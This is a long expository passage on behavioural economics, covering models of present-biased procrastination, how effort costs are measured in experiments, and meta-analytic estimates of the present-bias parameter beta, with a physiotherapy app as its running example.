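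The graph of this problem looks like a fan, with a row of waiting states that each link directly to the goal. Kleinberg and Oren prove that whenever the cost of inconsistency grows exponentially with the number of nodes, the graph must contain a large fan, possibly after merging some neighbouring nodes. Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014), in *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning*, found the exact limit. If a graph contains no fan with *k* links to the goal, the person's total cost is at most (1/β)ᵏ⁻² times the lowest possible cost. With β = 0.75 and no fan of five links, that is at most 2.4 times.

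These are worst cases, and few everyday jobs get 30 per cent harder every day. Repeated chances to postpone a task allow a small bias to do great damage.

A fixed β also makes the extreme prediction that a person in the fan either acts at once or waits until the very end. *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* (Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues, 2016) instead draws a new bias every day. In one example, a student's homework takes twice as much effort each day, as she forgets the lecture. On a third of days she has no bias and does the work. On the other days she gives present effort three times its normal weight, so she waits. She will usually finish within a few days, but her expected effort still grows exponentially with the time allowed. This is because the chance that she is still waiting falls by only a third each day while the effort doubles, so rare long delays dominate the average.

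How large the expected cost can get depends on how often large biases occur. If the multiplier on present costs is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3, the worst-case expected cost grows by about 12.5 per cent with each extra day. If the person has no bias on half of all days, and on the rest the excess over 1 follows the upper half of a standard normal curve, her expected cost is at most about 2.03 times the minimum for any task.

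The total cost of putting things off also depends on the task. A runner who skips training loses fitness, but never falls below the level she started from. In tasks like this, the total cost is at most the number of days times the original cost. A skier who keeps renting skis instead of buying them loses no progress. As long as she has some days with little or no bias, her expected cost stays within a fixed multiple of the minimum. If her bias were a constant multiplier of 3, she would rent all season.

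Gravin and colleagues assume that a person's bias on one day is independent of their bias on the next. This assumption works in the person's favour, because a single good day is enough to get the homework done. Someone whose bad days come in long runs would be closer to the fixed-β case.

### Choosing which tasks to add or remove

The teacher's deadline was easy to find because the course had only three weeks. In general, working out what to change is hard. Tang and colleagues proved that finding a set of deletions that gets a present-biased person to the goal is NP-hard, and so is finding the smallest set of rewards to place along the way. No known method solves every large case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

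Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, study a helper who can both add and remove steps and tries to get a person to complete certain required tasks with as few of these changes as possible. This problem is NP-hard even for graphs only slightly more complicated than a tree. It can also be hard when there are few stages, if there are many alternative ways to get from one stage to the next. It becomes manageable when the graph is close to a tree and the possible routes to the goal have only a few different total costs. These results matter for large workflows, but a programme like the shoulder patient's, with a handful of levels and two actions, is small enough for a computer to try every change.

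Their worked example also shows what such guidance can involve. Bob, an engineer with a β of ½, will get a reward of 36 for deploying a system. His manager, Alice, wants him to include a thorough evaluation, but every route that includes it seems to him to take 40 units of effort. She removes his favourite shortcut, so he sets out on another route that skips the evaluation and seems to take exactly 36. She has also added a link from the first stop on that route to the thorough one, and following it takes only 1 unit. When Bob reaches that stop, the thorough route seems to take less effort than his plan, so he switches and completes the evaluation.

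At the start, this route would have seemed to cost 41, and he would have refused it. Alice's plan therefore works because of his inconsistency. It also has no margin for error. If Bob's β were 0.49 instead of 0.5, his first route would seem to cost 36.4, and he would quit before starting. A designer who doesn't know β can at least check each route the planner might take, because Kleinberg and Oren proved that the number of different routes across all values of β is at most the number of edges in the graph.

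### When awareness makes people give in sooner

People who know their own bias have done better so far, but O'Donoghue and Rabin show that this can reverse when the reward, rather than the cost, is immediate. In their example, four films show on successive Saturdays and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to a person with a β of ½. In one version she has to miss one film to write a report, and in the other she has a coupon for only one film.

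| Person | Week she writes the report | Week she uses the coupon |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 1 | 4 |
| Naive | 4 | 3 |
| Sophisticated | 2 | 1 |

The naive person keeps her coupon for two weeks because she expects to use it on the best film, which is worth 6.5 to her from a distance. In week three she gives in and sees the film worth 8. The sophisticated person foresees that she would give in that week. In week two she would therefore choose between 5 now and half of 8 the next week, and would take the 5. She foresees that too, so in week one she chooses between 3 now and half of 5 later, and uses the coupon on the worst film. She would gladly let someone lock the coupon away until week four so that she could see the best film.

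When rewards are immediate, even a very small bias can seriously harm a sophisticated person, because expecting to give in later leads her to give in earlier, and expecting that leads her to give in earlier still. A naive person with a small bias loses little. O'Donoghue and Rabin apply this to addiction. Awareness of her bias should help a smoker who keeps planning to quit tomorrow, but someone who is sure she will get addicted eventually may decide she might as well start now. They think awareness helps in most real situations, and they suspect, but don't prove, that a little uncertainty about one's future behaviour would weaken this chain of reasoning.

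Awareness can also hide the bias from an observer. In another of their examples, a sophisticated student writes a paper on Friday night, although Saturday would be better, because she knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday. A person with no present bias would have waited until Saturday. Anyone judging the student by her timing would conclude that she was unusually patient.

The coupon result depends heavily on details such as the number of coupons. Suppose the films are worth 6, 11 and 21 over three weeks. With one coupon, the sophisticated person again uses it in the first week. With two coupons, and at most one film a week, she skips the first film and sees the two best, while the naive person sees the two worst. Skipping the first week acts as a commitment device, because it leaves her with two coupons and only two weeks to use them.

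## What an effort cost is and how it is measured

In the shoulder model, the effort cost *c* is a single number for how unpleasant it is to do a session, in the same units as the reward for recovering. Researchers cannot observe *c* directly, so they infer it from what people choose or report. But people can avoid a task for reasons other than effort.

### What belongs in the effort cost

*The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) defines effort as how intensely a person works, in mind or body, towards a goal. Difficulty is a property of the task. The two usually rise together, but someone may barely try at a difficult task if they think it is hopeless or badly paid.

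The effort cost is how much she minds the work, which is different from how hard she exerts herself. *Mental effort and discomfort* reports a study in which people rated their exertion and discomfort during a memory task. Changes in the two ratings correlated at 0.46, and only discomfort predicted whether people were willing to repeat the task. A model of choice therefore needs a *c* that tracks discomfort more than exertion.

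The time a task takes is a separate cost from the effort. Suppose an exercise session has an effort cost of 1 and clashes with a television programme that the patient values at 2. The total cost of exercising that evening is 3. A modeller who sets *c* to 3 will predict that evening correctly but will be wrong on evenings when there is nothing to watch, so the value of the programme belongs in the reward for skipping the session.

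Holton and Holton (2026), in *When do we experience effort?*, use two examples to help separate effort from missed opportunities. A woman forcing herself through a difficult book stops feeling effort once the book grips her, although television is as attractive as before. A cyclist riding up a steep hill to a party still feels the effort after hearing that Beyoncé has turned up. Holton and Holton conclude that effort is what people feel when they resist a signal such as pain, fatigue or boredom. The cyclist's case fits a model in which *c* stays the same however large the reward is. The woman's case fits it less well, because her effort disappeared when the task became more rewarding.

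Longer tasks also delay the reward, so an impatient person may avoid them even without minding the work. Chong, Apps and colleagues (2017), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying subjective valuation of effort costs*, ruled this out by making every trial last 14 seconds, regardless of difficulty. People may also avoid hard tasks for fear of failing, so the researchers gave participants enough training to earn the reward on more than 80 per cent of trials.

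An app needs these distinctions because the remedies differ. A patient who is short of time needs a shorter session or one at a better time of day, while a patient who finds the exercises painful needs gentler ones.

### What happens when a task doubles

A single value of *c* describes one task, so to predict what happens when the task gets bigger, a modeller needs a formula for how the cost grows. The table compares four formulas for a task that pays 10 and has an effort cost of 2, where *E* is the amount of effort, *R* is the reward and *a* is the person's sensitivity to effort.

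| Form | Value of doing the task | Cost if the effort doubles | Cost if only the reward doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | *R* − *aE* | 4 | 2 |
| Convex, with a power of 1.5 | *R* − *aE*¹·⁵ | 5.7 | 2 |
| Parabolic | *R* − *aE*² | 8 | 2 |
| Hyperbolic | *R*/(1 + *aE*) | 3.3 | 4 |

An effort cost is linear if each extra unit of effort is as unpleasant as the one before, which is what Aouad and colleagues assume for their workers. It is convex if each extra unit is worse than the last. The convex form that researchers test most often is the parabola. If the cost of exercise grew like a parabola, splitting a long session into two equal ones would halve the total cost, whereas a linear cost would stay the same.

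The hyperbolic model takes the formula for delay discounting and replaces delay with effort. Extra effort adds less to the cost when the task is already hard, and the cost is a share of the reward rather than a fixed amount. Doubling the reward therefore doubles the cost, which is odd if *c* is meant to measure how unpleasant the work is.

### Putting a price on mental effort

*What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) introduced cognitive effort discounting, a way to measure these costs. Participants did the n-back task, in which they watched letters appear one at a time and said whether each matched the letter *n* places earlier. Every level takes the same time, but the 1-back is easy, while the 4-back requires keeping four letters in mind and constantly updating them.

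Participants first practised each level. The experimenters labelled the levels by colour so that the numbers would not influence the prices people put on them. Participants then chose between repeating the 1-back for $1 and repeating a harder level for $2. The experimenters raised the offer for the 1-back each time a participant chose the harder level and lowered it each time she chose the 1-back. The first change was 50 cents, and each later change was half the one before. After six choices, they took the resulting offer as her indifference point, the amount at which she likes both options equally. They then picked one of her choices at random and paid her to repeat the level she had chosen four times. The pay depended on her keeping up her effort, not on her scores.

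Suppose a woman would be equally happy with $2 for the 4-back and 98 cents for the 1-back. She chooses $1 for the 1-back over $2 for the 4-back, so the offer for the 1-back drops to 50 cents. She then chooses the 4-back, and keeps choosing it as the offer rises to 75, 87.5, 93.75 and 96.9 cents. After her sixth choice, the offer is 98 cents.

This was the average result for the 25 younger adults in the experiment. In effect, they gave up $1.02 to avoid the harder task. If effort costs are subtracted from rewards, then

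2 − *c*₄ = 0.98 − *c*₁,

where *c*₄ and *c*₁ are the costs of the 4-back and the 1-back, so *c*₄ is $1.02 more than *c*₁. The method measures only this difference. Someone who hated both tasks equally would seem to have no effort cost at all.

The indifference point for 25 adults aged 63 to 88 was only 40 cents. Differences in skill did not explain this, because older people valued hard levels less than younger people did even when the two groups were equally accurate. A later meta-analysis, *Aging and Economic Preferences*, found no significant effect of age on effort preferences overall, but some evidence of one for mental effort.

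A second experiment tested whether the cost is a fixed amount. When the 3-back paid $1, people valued the offer at 60 cents on average, a loss of 40 cents. If the cost were fixed, a $5 offer would have been worth $4.60. They valued it at $3.07, a loss of $1.93, so the loss was about 40 per cent both times. Westbrook and colleagues conclude that people do not simply subtract a cost. But these are averages, and nobody could report a cost above the amount on offer, so the same figures could come from a group in which two-fifths had a fixed cost of more than $5 and the rest had none.

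Johnson and Most (2022), in *Taking the path of least resistance now, but not later*, used a similar method to measure how much of a $20 reward students would give up to avoid typing words backwards. Avoiding 25 words was worth $4.61 to them, 50 words $8.81 and 100 words $12.37. Going from 25 to 50 words nearly doubled the amount, but going from 50 to 100 raised it by only 40 per cent. Longer lists also took more time, so these amounts include the value of that time. The second increase may be smaller partly because no one could give up more than $20.

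Chong and colleagues compared mental and physical effort in the same people. The mental task was to watch a stream of letters and switch attention to another stream between one and six times. The physical task was to squeeze a handle at between 8 and 33 per cent of maximum strength. Participants chose between the easiest level for one credit and harder levels for up to ten credits, and later had to perform ten of their choices. The best of 36 models used a hyperbola for mental effort and a parabola for physical effort. If that is right, doubling the demands of a mental task less than doubles its cost, while doubling the force of a grip quadruples it.

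Further evidence favours subtracting a cost for physical work. *Using metabolic energy to quantify the subjective value of physical effort* measured effort by the energy people burned. Subtracting a cost predicted choices better than a hyperbola did for 17 of 20 participants.

### Do people dislike effort itself?

People may turn down hard tasks to avoid boredom or a poor score, rather than because they find effort unpleasant. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) looked at feelings instead of choices. It combined 170 studies, covering 358 tasks and 4,670 people. The studies used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire people fill in after a task. One item asks how hard they had to work, and another asks how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they were.

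Tasks that scored one point higher for effort on a 100-point scale scored 0.85 points higher for negative feeling, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.73 to 0.96. The researchers tested whether 15 features of the tasks and participants, including education, job experience and feedback, changed this relationship. Only region did; the link was weaker in Asia than in Europe and North America, though still clear.

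This is strong evidence that tasks which feel like hard work also tend to be frustrating, but weaker evidence that effort causes the frustration. In *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026) object that the effort item measures how difficult the task was, not how intensely people thought. They also doubt that the studies included thinking that people start for their own reasons, such as doing a crossword at breakfast. Theories of intrinsic motivation predict that this kind of thinking should feel better the more effort goes into it.

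Inzlicht and colleagues accept that effort is usually costly, but collect cases in which it adds value. They call this the effort paradox. Mountaineers like mountains that are hard to climb. People pay more for furniture they assembled themselves than for identical ready-made pieces, and give more to a charity when the fundraiser is a five-mile run than when it is a picnic. Many animals will work for food even when the same food is available free. Training can also make effort more attractive. Students and children whom experimenters rewarded for hard mental tasks later persisted longer at unrelated tasks.

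Some of these cases do not conflict with a positive *c*. Someone can like a bookcase more after building it without having looked forward to building it. Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025), in *Effort Can Have Positive, Negative, and Nonmonotonic Impacts on Outcome Value*, tested the difference between future and past effort with 91 people, who chose between money and a mug that came with a climb of 45 to 270 stairs. Among people who had tried a stair machine and could win a real mug, a longer climb lowered the mug's value if the climb was still to come and raised it if they were told they had already done it. An app predicting tonight's session needs the value when the effort is still to come.

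Even before a climb, however, more stairs always lowered the value of the mug for some people and raised it for others. For a third group, the direction changed as the climb got longer. Marcowski and colleagues predicted choices best with a formula that includes both a benefit and a cost of effort, each growing at its own rate.

Another explanation for enjoyable hard work, from David and colleagues, is that people play chess despite the effort. In the notation used here, chess has a positive *c* and a larger reward. A model that gives chess a negative *c* would predict the same games, but the two explanations differ on how players would react if chess were easier. Players who put up with the effort should welcome an easier game that was just as interesting, while making it easier would spoil it for players who enjoy the effort. A physiotherapist deciding whether to simplify a patient's exercises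 also needs to know whether the patient enjoys the effort or puts up with it.

Psychologists measure enjoyment of thinking with the Need for Cognition Scale, a questionnaire that includes statements such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun". Johnson and Most found that people with higher scores gave up less money to avoid effort, with a correlation of 0.31 between the score and the value they put on effortful rewards. Yang and Holroyd (2026), in *Temporal dynamics of effort discounting*, found no significant relationship. In their first two experiments, people's enjoyment of the particular task was a better predictor. For an app, asking a patient whether she enjoys her exercises is therefore likely to be more informative than asking whether she generally likes a challenge.

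The usual method never offers less money for the harder task than for the easier one, so it cannot detect people who prefer the harder task. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, most people preferred the easy task, but some occasionally chose the difficult one, more often as the prospect of reward rose.

### Effort now and effort later

Johnson and Most asked their students to imagine doing the typing now, in a day or in a month. They analysed answers from 72 people. The table shows how much of the $20 these people would give up, on average, to avoid the work.

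| Words to type backwards | Now | In a day | In a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $4.61 | $4.14 | $3.96 |
| 50 | $8.81 | $6.85 | $6.97 |
| 75 | $10.03 | $8.56 | $8.06 |
| 100 | $12.37 | $10.96 | $9.83 |

People minded the work less when it was further away. Averaged over the four lists, the change between now and a day away was clear, but the change between a day and a month away was not statistically significant, which looks like present bias. For lists of 50 words or more, the price of effort a month away was about 0.8 times its price now, much as if people multiplied later effort by a constant β.

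The design makes that reading uncertain, because the payment was delayed along with the work. Students compared, for example, $12 in a month with typing 75 words in a month for $20. If people applied the same β to money and effort, it would multiply both options and cancel out, so the extra money they required for the typing would not change. The result therefore suggests that people discounted effort more steeply than money. The students also answered the questions about typing now first and those about typing in a month last, so practice or boredom may have contributed to the result.

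The effect of delay on the price of effort also varied between people. Among the third who least enjoyed thinking, the price fell from $11.55 for effort now to $8.83 for effort in a month, while among the third who most enjoyed it, the price fell only from $7.36 to $6.97. If everyone had the same β and differed only in *c*, both prices would have fallen by the same proportion.

To separate the work from the money, Yang and Holroyd set six times for the work, from immediately to a month away, and always paid people a month later. In the first experiment, 40 people could earn £10 by typing between 50 and 200 words backwards. Delay made a significant difference only for 200 words. In the second, 45 people could earn £2 for n-back tasks, and delay mattered only for the 5-back and 6-back. Putting the 6-back off for a week raised its value by about 18 pence.

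They conclude that people prefer to postpone effort only when there is a lot of it. There is a simpler explanation, which follows from the ordinary model. Set δ to 1. Doing a task now for £10 in a month is worth 10β − *c*, and receiving £*m* in a month for no work is worth β*m*. These are equal when

*m* = 10 − *c*/β.

If the work is due later, β applies to the effort as well, and the indifference point is 10 − *c*. Delay therefore raises the indifference point by *c*(1 − β)/β, the same as the threshold for putting off a job. If β is 0.8, the increase is £1 for a task with an effort cost of £4, but only 10 pence for one with an effort cost of 40 pence. The first experiment measured each person's indifference point only to within £1, so it could easily have missed the smaller effect. Finding a difference only for hard tasks therefore does not show that people treat easy ones differently.

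Fatigue may also explain part of the result. In the n-back experiments, people made their choices after twelve practice runs, so they may have turned down immediate work because they were tired. Yang and Holroyd acknowledge this and suggest holding the practice on another day. Fatigue is less of a concern in the typing experiment, where people had practised only 50 words, but the evidence there is also weaker. Participants expected to do the work they chose, but the experimenters paid them without requiring it, so nobody had to return a month later to type.

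The third experiment compared 58 people who had few or no symptoms of depression with 50 who had severe symptoms. Delay made the 3-back and harder tasks more acceptable to the first group. The depressed group valued effortful rewards less overall, and delay made almost no difference to them. If the same is true of exercise, asking a depressed patient to commit in advance may achieve little, because she would dislike next week's session about as much as tonight's.

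### When one fixed cost is enough

A fixed *c* is easiest to defend when one person repeats one physical task of constant size. The shoulder exercises come close to this, and the experiments on physical effort support subtracting a cost from the reward. But the sessions may hurt less as the shoulder heals. The model already has a state for each level of recovery, so each state could have its own *c*. If the app also changes how hard the exercises are, doubling the effort may not double the cost.

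Applying one person's *c* from one kind of task to another is harder to justify. Chong and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.22 between people's sensitivity to mental and physical effort, which was not statistically significant. The app could therefore infer little about how a patient feels about lifting her arm from the fact that she hates paperwork.

For mental work, a fixed *c* may also be wrong when the stakes change. Checking an AI's answer may take the same amount of thinking whether $1 or $5 depends on it, so with a fixed cost, the larger sum should make checking much more attractive. If the cost grows with the reward, as the averages from Westbrook and colleagues suggest, people will check less often at high stakes than a fixed-cost model predicts.

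A modeller who simulates many different people should not draw their effort costs (*c*) and discount factors (γ) independently. Westbrook and colleagues tested 33 people on both, and those who gave up more money to avoid mental effort also tended to discount delayed money more steeply. Each measure accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in the other. A patient with a high *c* is therefore somewhat more likely to have a low γ, and she may still skip her exercises if an app corrects only one of them.

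## How strong present bias is in experiments

The examples of delay so far used a β of 0.75, 0.8 or ½, which keeps the arithmetic easy. Researchers have known since the early 1980s that people are more impatient over short delays than long ones, but estimates of β from real choices are fairly recent. The oldest of the 81 estimates that Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021) collected for *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* dates from 2009. Of the 81, 68 come from choices about money.

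### Why money is a poor test

In a typical money experiment, researchers ask participants what payment today they would value as much as $50 in a month, and what payment in a month they would value as much as $50 in two months. Someone who answers $40 and $45 needs more compensation for waiting when the wait starts now. Dividing 40 by 45 gives a β of 0.89.

But people don't have to spend money when they get it. Suppose a woman can have $100 today or $110 in a month, and her credit card charges 2 per cent a month. Even if she badly wants to spend $100 today, she should choose the $110, put today's spending on the card and repay $102 when the money comes. Her choice then reflects her cost of borrowing, not how she weighs pleasure now against pleasure later.

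Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, cite several experiments in which present bias almost vanished once researchers made later payments reliable and as easy to collect as earlier ones.

People often don't act on the options described in the borrowing argument. In the money part of their own experiment, Augenblick and colleagues found that participants discounted at somewhere between 40 and 140 per cent a year. People who compared each offer with ordinary bank rates would not turn down returns that high. Money choices therefore reflect some mixture of impatience, interest rates and habit, which makes a β estimated from them hard to interpret.

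### Dividing up unpleasant work

Augenblick and colleagues replaced money with real-effort tasks, meaning tedious work that nobody can save up or borrow. They recruited 102 people at Berkeley for a seven-week study. Participants transcribed rows of blurred Greek letters and cleared lines in the video game Tetris. Each task took a little under a minute. Everyone who finished the study received $100 in the last week, however they had divided the work.

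In week 1, participants divided each job between a date one week away and a date two weeks away, at five exchange rates. Depending on the rate, taking a task off the first date added between two-thirds of a task and two tasks to the second. In week 2, when the first date had arrived, they answered the same questions again without seeing their earlier answers. The experimenters then drew one of the 20 answers at random, with a 90 per cent chance of picking one from week 2, and participants had to do the work it specified.

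Before each round of choices, everyone had to do ten tasks of each job. Participants therefore had to log on every week, even if they moved all their other work to one date. They had also just done the same amount of work each time they chose.

A week ahead, the 80 people in the main analysis gave the first date 26.6 tasks on average. On the day itself they wanted to do 24.1. To turn this drop into a β, Augenblick and colleagues assumed that work gets more unpleasant at an increasing rate. A person facing *e*₁ tasks today and *e*₂ tasks in a week then tries to minimise

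(*e*₁ + 10)ᵖ + βδ⁷(*e*₂ + 10)ᵖ,

where the tens are the compulsory tasks, δ is a daily factor and *p* measures how fast the unpleasantness grows. In week 1 both dates lie in the future, so β has no effect. The change between the two weeks therefore reveals β, while people's responses to the exchange rates reveal *p*.

The estimates were 1.59 for *p*, 1.00 for δ and 0.888 for β (standard error 0.033). At an exchange rate of one to one, someone with these parameters would plan 25 tasks for each date but, when the first date came, would want to do 21.5 and leave 28.5 for the second. A replication in the 2015 published version gave nearly the same β.

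The same people showed little present bias about money, although the experimenters paid the immediate amounts in cash on the spot. Their β for money was 0.974, or 0.988 when the analysis used only three-week delays, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. People's β for money had almost no correlation with their β for work (−0.05). In data from the whole experiment, people classed as present-biased from their money choices were only slightly more likely to be present-biased about work.

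Participants also varied widely around the average. About 56 per cent were present-biased about work, but 29 per cent had the opposite bias and wanted to do more on the day than they had planned.

In week 4, participants could choose whether the next round should favour their advance answers or their answers on the day. Favouring the advance answers served as a commitment device, and 47 of the 80 participants chose it when it was free, but 91 per cent turned it down when it cost 25 cents. Those who accepted the free commitment had cut their work by an average of 3.6 tasks when the first date arrived in week 2, compared with 0.9 tasks among those who declined it.

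The model predicts that low price, so it need not mean people were indifferent to commitment. For the person who plans 25 and 25 but drifts to 21.5 and 28.5, sticking to the plan makes the work only about half a per cent less unpleasant overall. She has about an hour of work in total, so at $15 an hour the commitment is worth about 7 cents. The share who accepted it for free is not strong evidence of self-knowledge, since half would accept if everyone tossed a coin. The people who accepted were more biased on average than those who declined, which is better evidence.

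### How much people foresee

A more direct method is to ask people what they will do and then see whether they do it. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) followed 100 people for seven weeks. Participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, both immediately and on later dates, and predicted their future choices. They wanted 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks in the present than on any future date, which implies a β of 0.83. When predicting their choices, they allowed for only 9 to 18 per cent of this bias.

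In the notation for partial naivety, someone with a β of 0.83 therefore believes that her future β will be about 0.97 or 0.98. By the delay rule given earlier, she puts off a one-off job if a day's delay loses her less than about 0.2*c*, but she expects to do it tomorrow unless the loss is below about 0.03*c*. If the daily loss is between those figures, she delays endlessly, as described earlier. Such limited awareness is compatible with 47 people accepting a free commitment, because even a slight suspicion of one's own future present bias is reason enough to accept it.

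Augenblick and Rabin found another error of about the same size. People wanted 4 to 12 per cent fewer tasks, including future ones, when asked just after working than just before. They seem to have projected their present tiredness onto later dates, which psychologists call projection bias. Researchers who asked about immediate work when people were tired and about future work when they were fresh would mistake this for present bias. An app designed to get a patient to agree to next week's sessions should probably ask before tonight's session.

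People predict other people's present bias more accurately than their own. Fedyk (2016), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, ran a similar four-week experiment at Harvard in which participants chose about 3.3 fewer rounds of work when the work was immediate. They predicted virtually none of this change in themselves, but they expected other participants to cut back by about 1.4 rounds. In a classroom survey for the same paper, students were much too optimistic about how early they would hand something in, but nearly right about their classmates. Asking a patient how often people like her skip their exercises may therefore predict her behaviour better than asking about her own plans.

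### Averages across many studies

Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, combined 86 studies. For money, they estimated β at 0.938 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) after correcting for selective reporting, the tendency of researchers or journals to favour results that show the expected effect. For rewards other than money, β was 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias about work was stronger than about money and weaker than about consumption. Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, reports their average β for twelve studies of work as 0.82.

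In their 2021 version, which covered 62 papers, Cheung and colleagues estimated a corrected β of 0.87 for money and an uncorrected β of 0.66 for other rewards. Both estimates of present bias have since shrunk considerably. They also found in that version that adults in general were more present-biased than university students. Many of the effort experiments use students, so the average patient may have a lower β than the average participant.

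*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) covers 220 estimates of the present-bias parameter from 28 articles, all from experiments in which people divide money or work between two dates. A value of 1 means no present bias, and lower values mean stronger bias. In the 2019 working paper, the average was between 0.97 and 1 for money and between 0.88 and 0.91 for work, before correcting for selective reporting.

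How much to correct the work figure for selective publication is less clear. If researchers report whatever they find, imprecise estimates should scatter evenly around the precise ones. In Imai and colleagues' nine effort studies, imprecise estimates tended to be lower, as one would expect if some small studies that found no bias were never published. Extending this trend to a perfectly precise study gives a β of 0.993, or practically no bias. Two other corrections give 0.904 and 0.927, and Imai and colleagues settle on 0.90 to 0.93.

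Cheung and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign of selective reporting for rewards other than money. *Present Bias in Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2026), a bachelor's thesis at Charles University, supports Imai and colleagues on this point. It covers a larger collection, 1,050 estimates from 130 studies, and finds signs of selective reporting mainly in field studies and studies of real effort. Its average β across all rewards is 0.919, which rises to between 0.95 and 0.99 after correction for selective reporting.

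About a dozen effort studies are too few to settle this statistically. Imprecise studies may also differ from precise ones for legitimate reasons, such as using more unpleasant tasks. Most of the averages for work lie between 0.82 and 0.93, which seems the fairest summary of typical experiments.

### Choices that are certain to count

In most of these experiments, each choice has only a small chance of taking effect. Reddinger suspected that this weakens present bias, because a reward may need to be certain as well as immediate to tempt people. An older experiment by Keren and Roelofsma, with imaginary money, supports this idea. When payments were certain, 82 per cent of people preferred $50 now to $55 in four weeks, but only 37 per cent preferred the $50 when both payments were delayed by a further 26 weeks. When each payment had a 50 per cent chance of arriving, the figures were 39 and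 33 per cent, so present bias had almost disappeared.

Reddinger tested this with real work in 2019, asking online workers to count the zeros in rows of digits. On a Monday they divided 360 rows between that Wednesday and the next, and on the first Wednesday they divided them again. In the baseline group, each worker made ten choices, each with a 10 per cent chance of deciding their work. Their β was 0.895, close to the Berkeley figure. In another group, workers knew from the start which exchange rate would apply, and some learned on the first Wednesday, before choosing, that their choice that day would decide their work. Reddinger estimates a β of 0.281 for these informed workers, so they cared 3.6 times as much about effort that day as about effort the following week.

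The design and the data support the direction of this result much better than its size. Only 30 of the people in the analysis made a Wednesday choice that was certain to count. The standard error is 0.190, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.65.

The estimate also depends on the statistical method. β and how fast work becomes unpleasant cannot both be estimated from a choice at a single exchange rate, so Reddinger took the latter from the baseline group. Estimating everything together from the same data gives a β of 0.581 under certainty and 1.009 in the baseline group. These were the main results in Reddinger's 2024 draft. Reddinger now argues that the joint method gives too much weight to one exchange rate, which is reasonable, but the change halves the headline number.

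The exchange rate also makes low values of β hard to tell apart. According to the budget equation and the workers' screens, moving all the work to the second Wednesday reduced it from 360 rows to 288, although Reddinger writes that putting the work off meant doing 25 per cent more of it. The estimate allows for this, but the rate made postponing everything attractive. By Reddinger's own numbers, anyone with a β below about 0.26 would make that same choice.

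Certainty may not have caused the difference, either. Workers who knew the exchange rate but had only a 50 per cent chance that their choice would count had a β of 0.336, almost as low as under full certainty. Those who did not know the rate and had a 20 per cent chance had a β of 0.775. Present bias may grow quickly as the chance rises from 20 to 50 per cent, or people may respond more strongly when they have one real choice to think about instead of five.

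Everyday choices normally take effect, so the experiment is good reason to suspect that the usual method understates present bias, but it doesn't justify using the value 0.281 in a model of a patient.

### People who want to get it over with

Freeman and Laughren (2024), in *Task completion without commitment*, found a surprising result in the opposite direction. Their participants had to complete one task within a few days to earn a fixed payment at the end of the week, and the number of chores in the task depended on the day. For example, a schedule might require 16 chores on day 1, 20 on day 2 or 25 on day 3. For each schedule, participants chose "today" or "not today". If they waited, they chose again the next day, and they could commit themselves only by doing the work. The experimenters had randomly picked one schedule to be the real one.

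When participants could choose between two dates, they chose to do the work immediately 78 per cent of the time. They did so 52 per cent of the time even when waiting would have meant fewer chores. If every chore is equally unpleasant and δ is 1, someone who does 20 chores today to avoid 16 tomorrow must have a β above 1.25, which means she gives later effort more weight than present effort, the reverse of present bias.

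Freeman and Laughren also found that 50 of 82 people were time-consistent in every test. This is weaker evidence against present bias than it seems, because 29 of the 50 always did the work on day 1 if they could. The test compares a person's day 1 preferences between later dates with what she does when the first of those dates comes. Someone who does the work on day 1 reveals no preference between later dates, so she automatically passes in any schedule that lets her work that day.

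Finishing early didn't save participants a login, since everyone had to log in daily, and reminders meant that nobody had to keep the task in mind. Freeman and Laughren show that dread of unfinished work doesn't explain the results well either, because a model of dread strong enough to fit their data would wrongly predict early work in the Berkeley experiment too. They think people may feel a fixed dislike of leaving something unpleasant for later, or may be eager to get started.

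The kind of task may also matter. Freeman and Laughren's participants could finish the whole task, whereas participants at Berkeley always had more work the following week. A physiotherapy programme is more like the Berkeley experiment, because doing Monday's session does not remove Tuesday's. Booking the first appointment is a task that a patient can finish, and some patients may do it sooner than a model with β below 1 predicts.

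### Impatience or difficulty?

All these estimates treat choices as evidence of how much people care about the present. But people may discount steeply over short delays because they find the future hard to evaluate.

Gabaix and Laibson work this out in *Myopia and Discounting* for a person who is perfectly patient. She cannot tell exactly what a future reward will be worth to her, and has only a noisy estimate that gets noisier with distance. It is sensible for her to trust a noisy estimate less and to lean towards what such rewards are usually worth. Suppose that usual value is zero, that rewards vary around it with variance *A*, and that each step of delay adds noise with variance *N*. Her best guess for a reward *d* steps away is then her estimate multiplied by

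*A*/(*A* + *Nd*) = 1/(1 + *kd*), where *k* = *N*/*A*.

This is the hyperbolic formula, although she is not impatient. If the noise per step is a fifth of the variation in rewards, she acts as if a reward one step away had 0.83 of its value and a reward seven steps away had 0.42.

In *Complexity and Time* (2023), Enke, Graeber and Oprea asked people to value a sum that shrinks by a fixed percentage a given number of times, with whatever is left paid immediately. Because there is no delay, the right answer is a calculation that doesn't depend on impatience. People still produced the hyperbolic pattern, marking the sum down too much for the first few steps and too little for later ones. Those who made these errors tended to show the same pattern in choices about real delays, as did people who were unsure of their answers or gave inconsistent ones.

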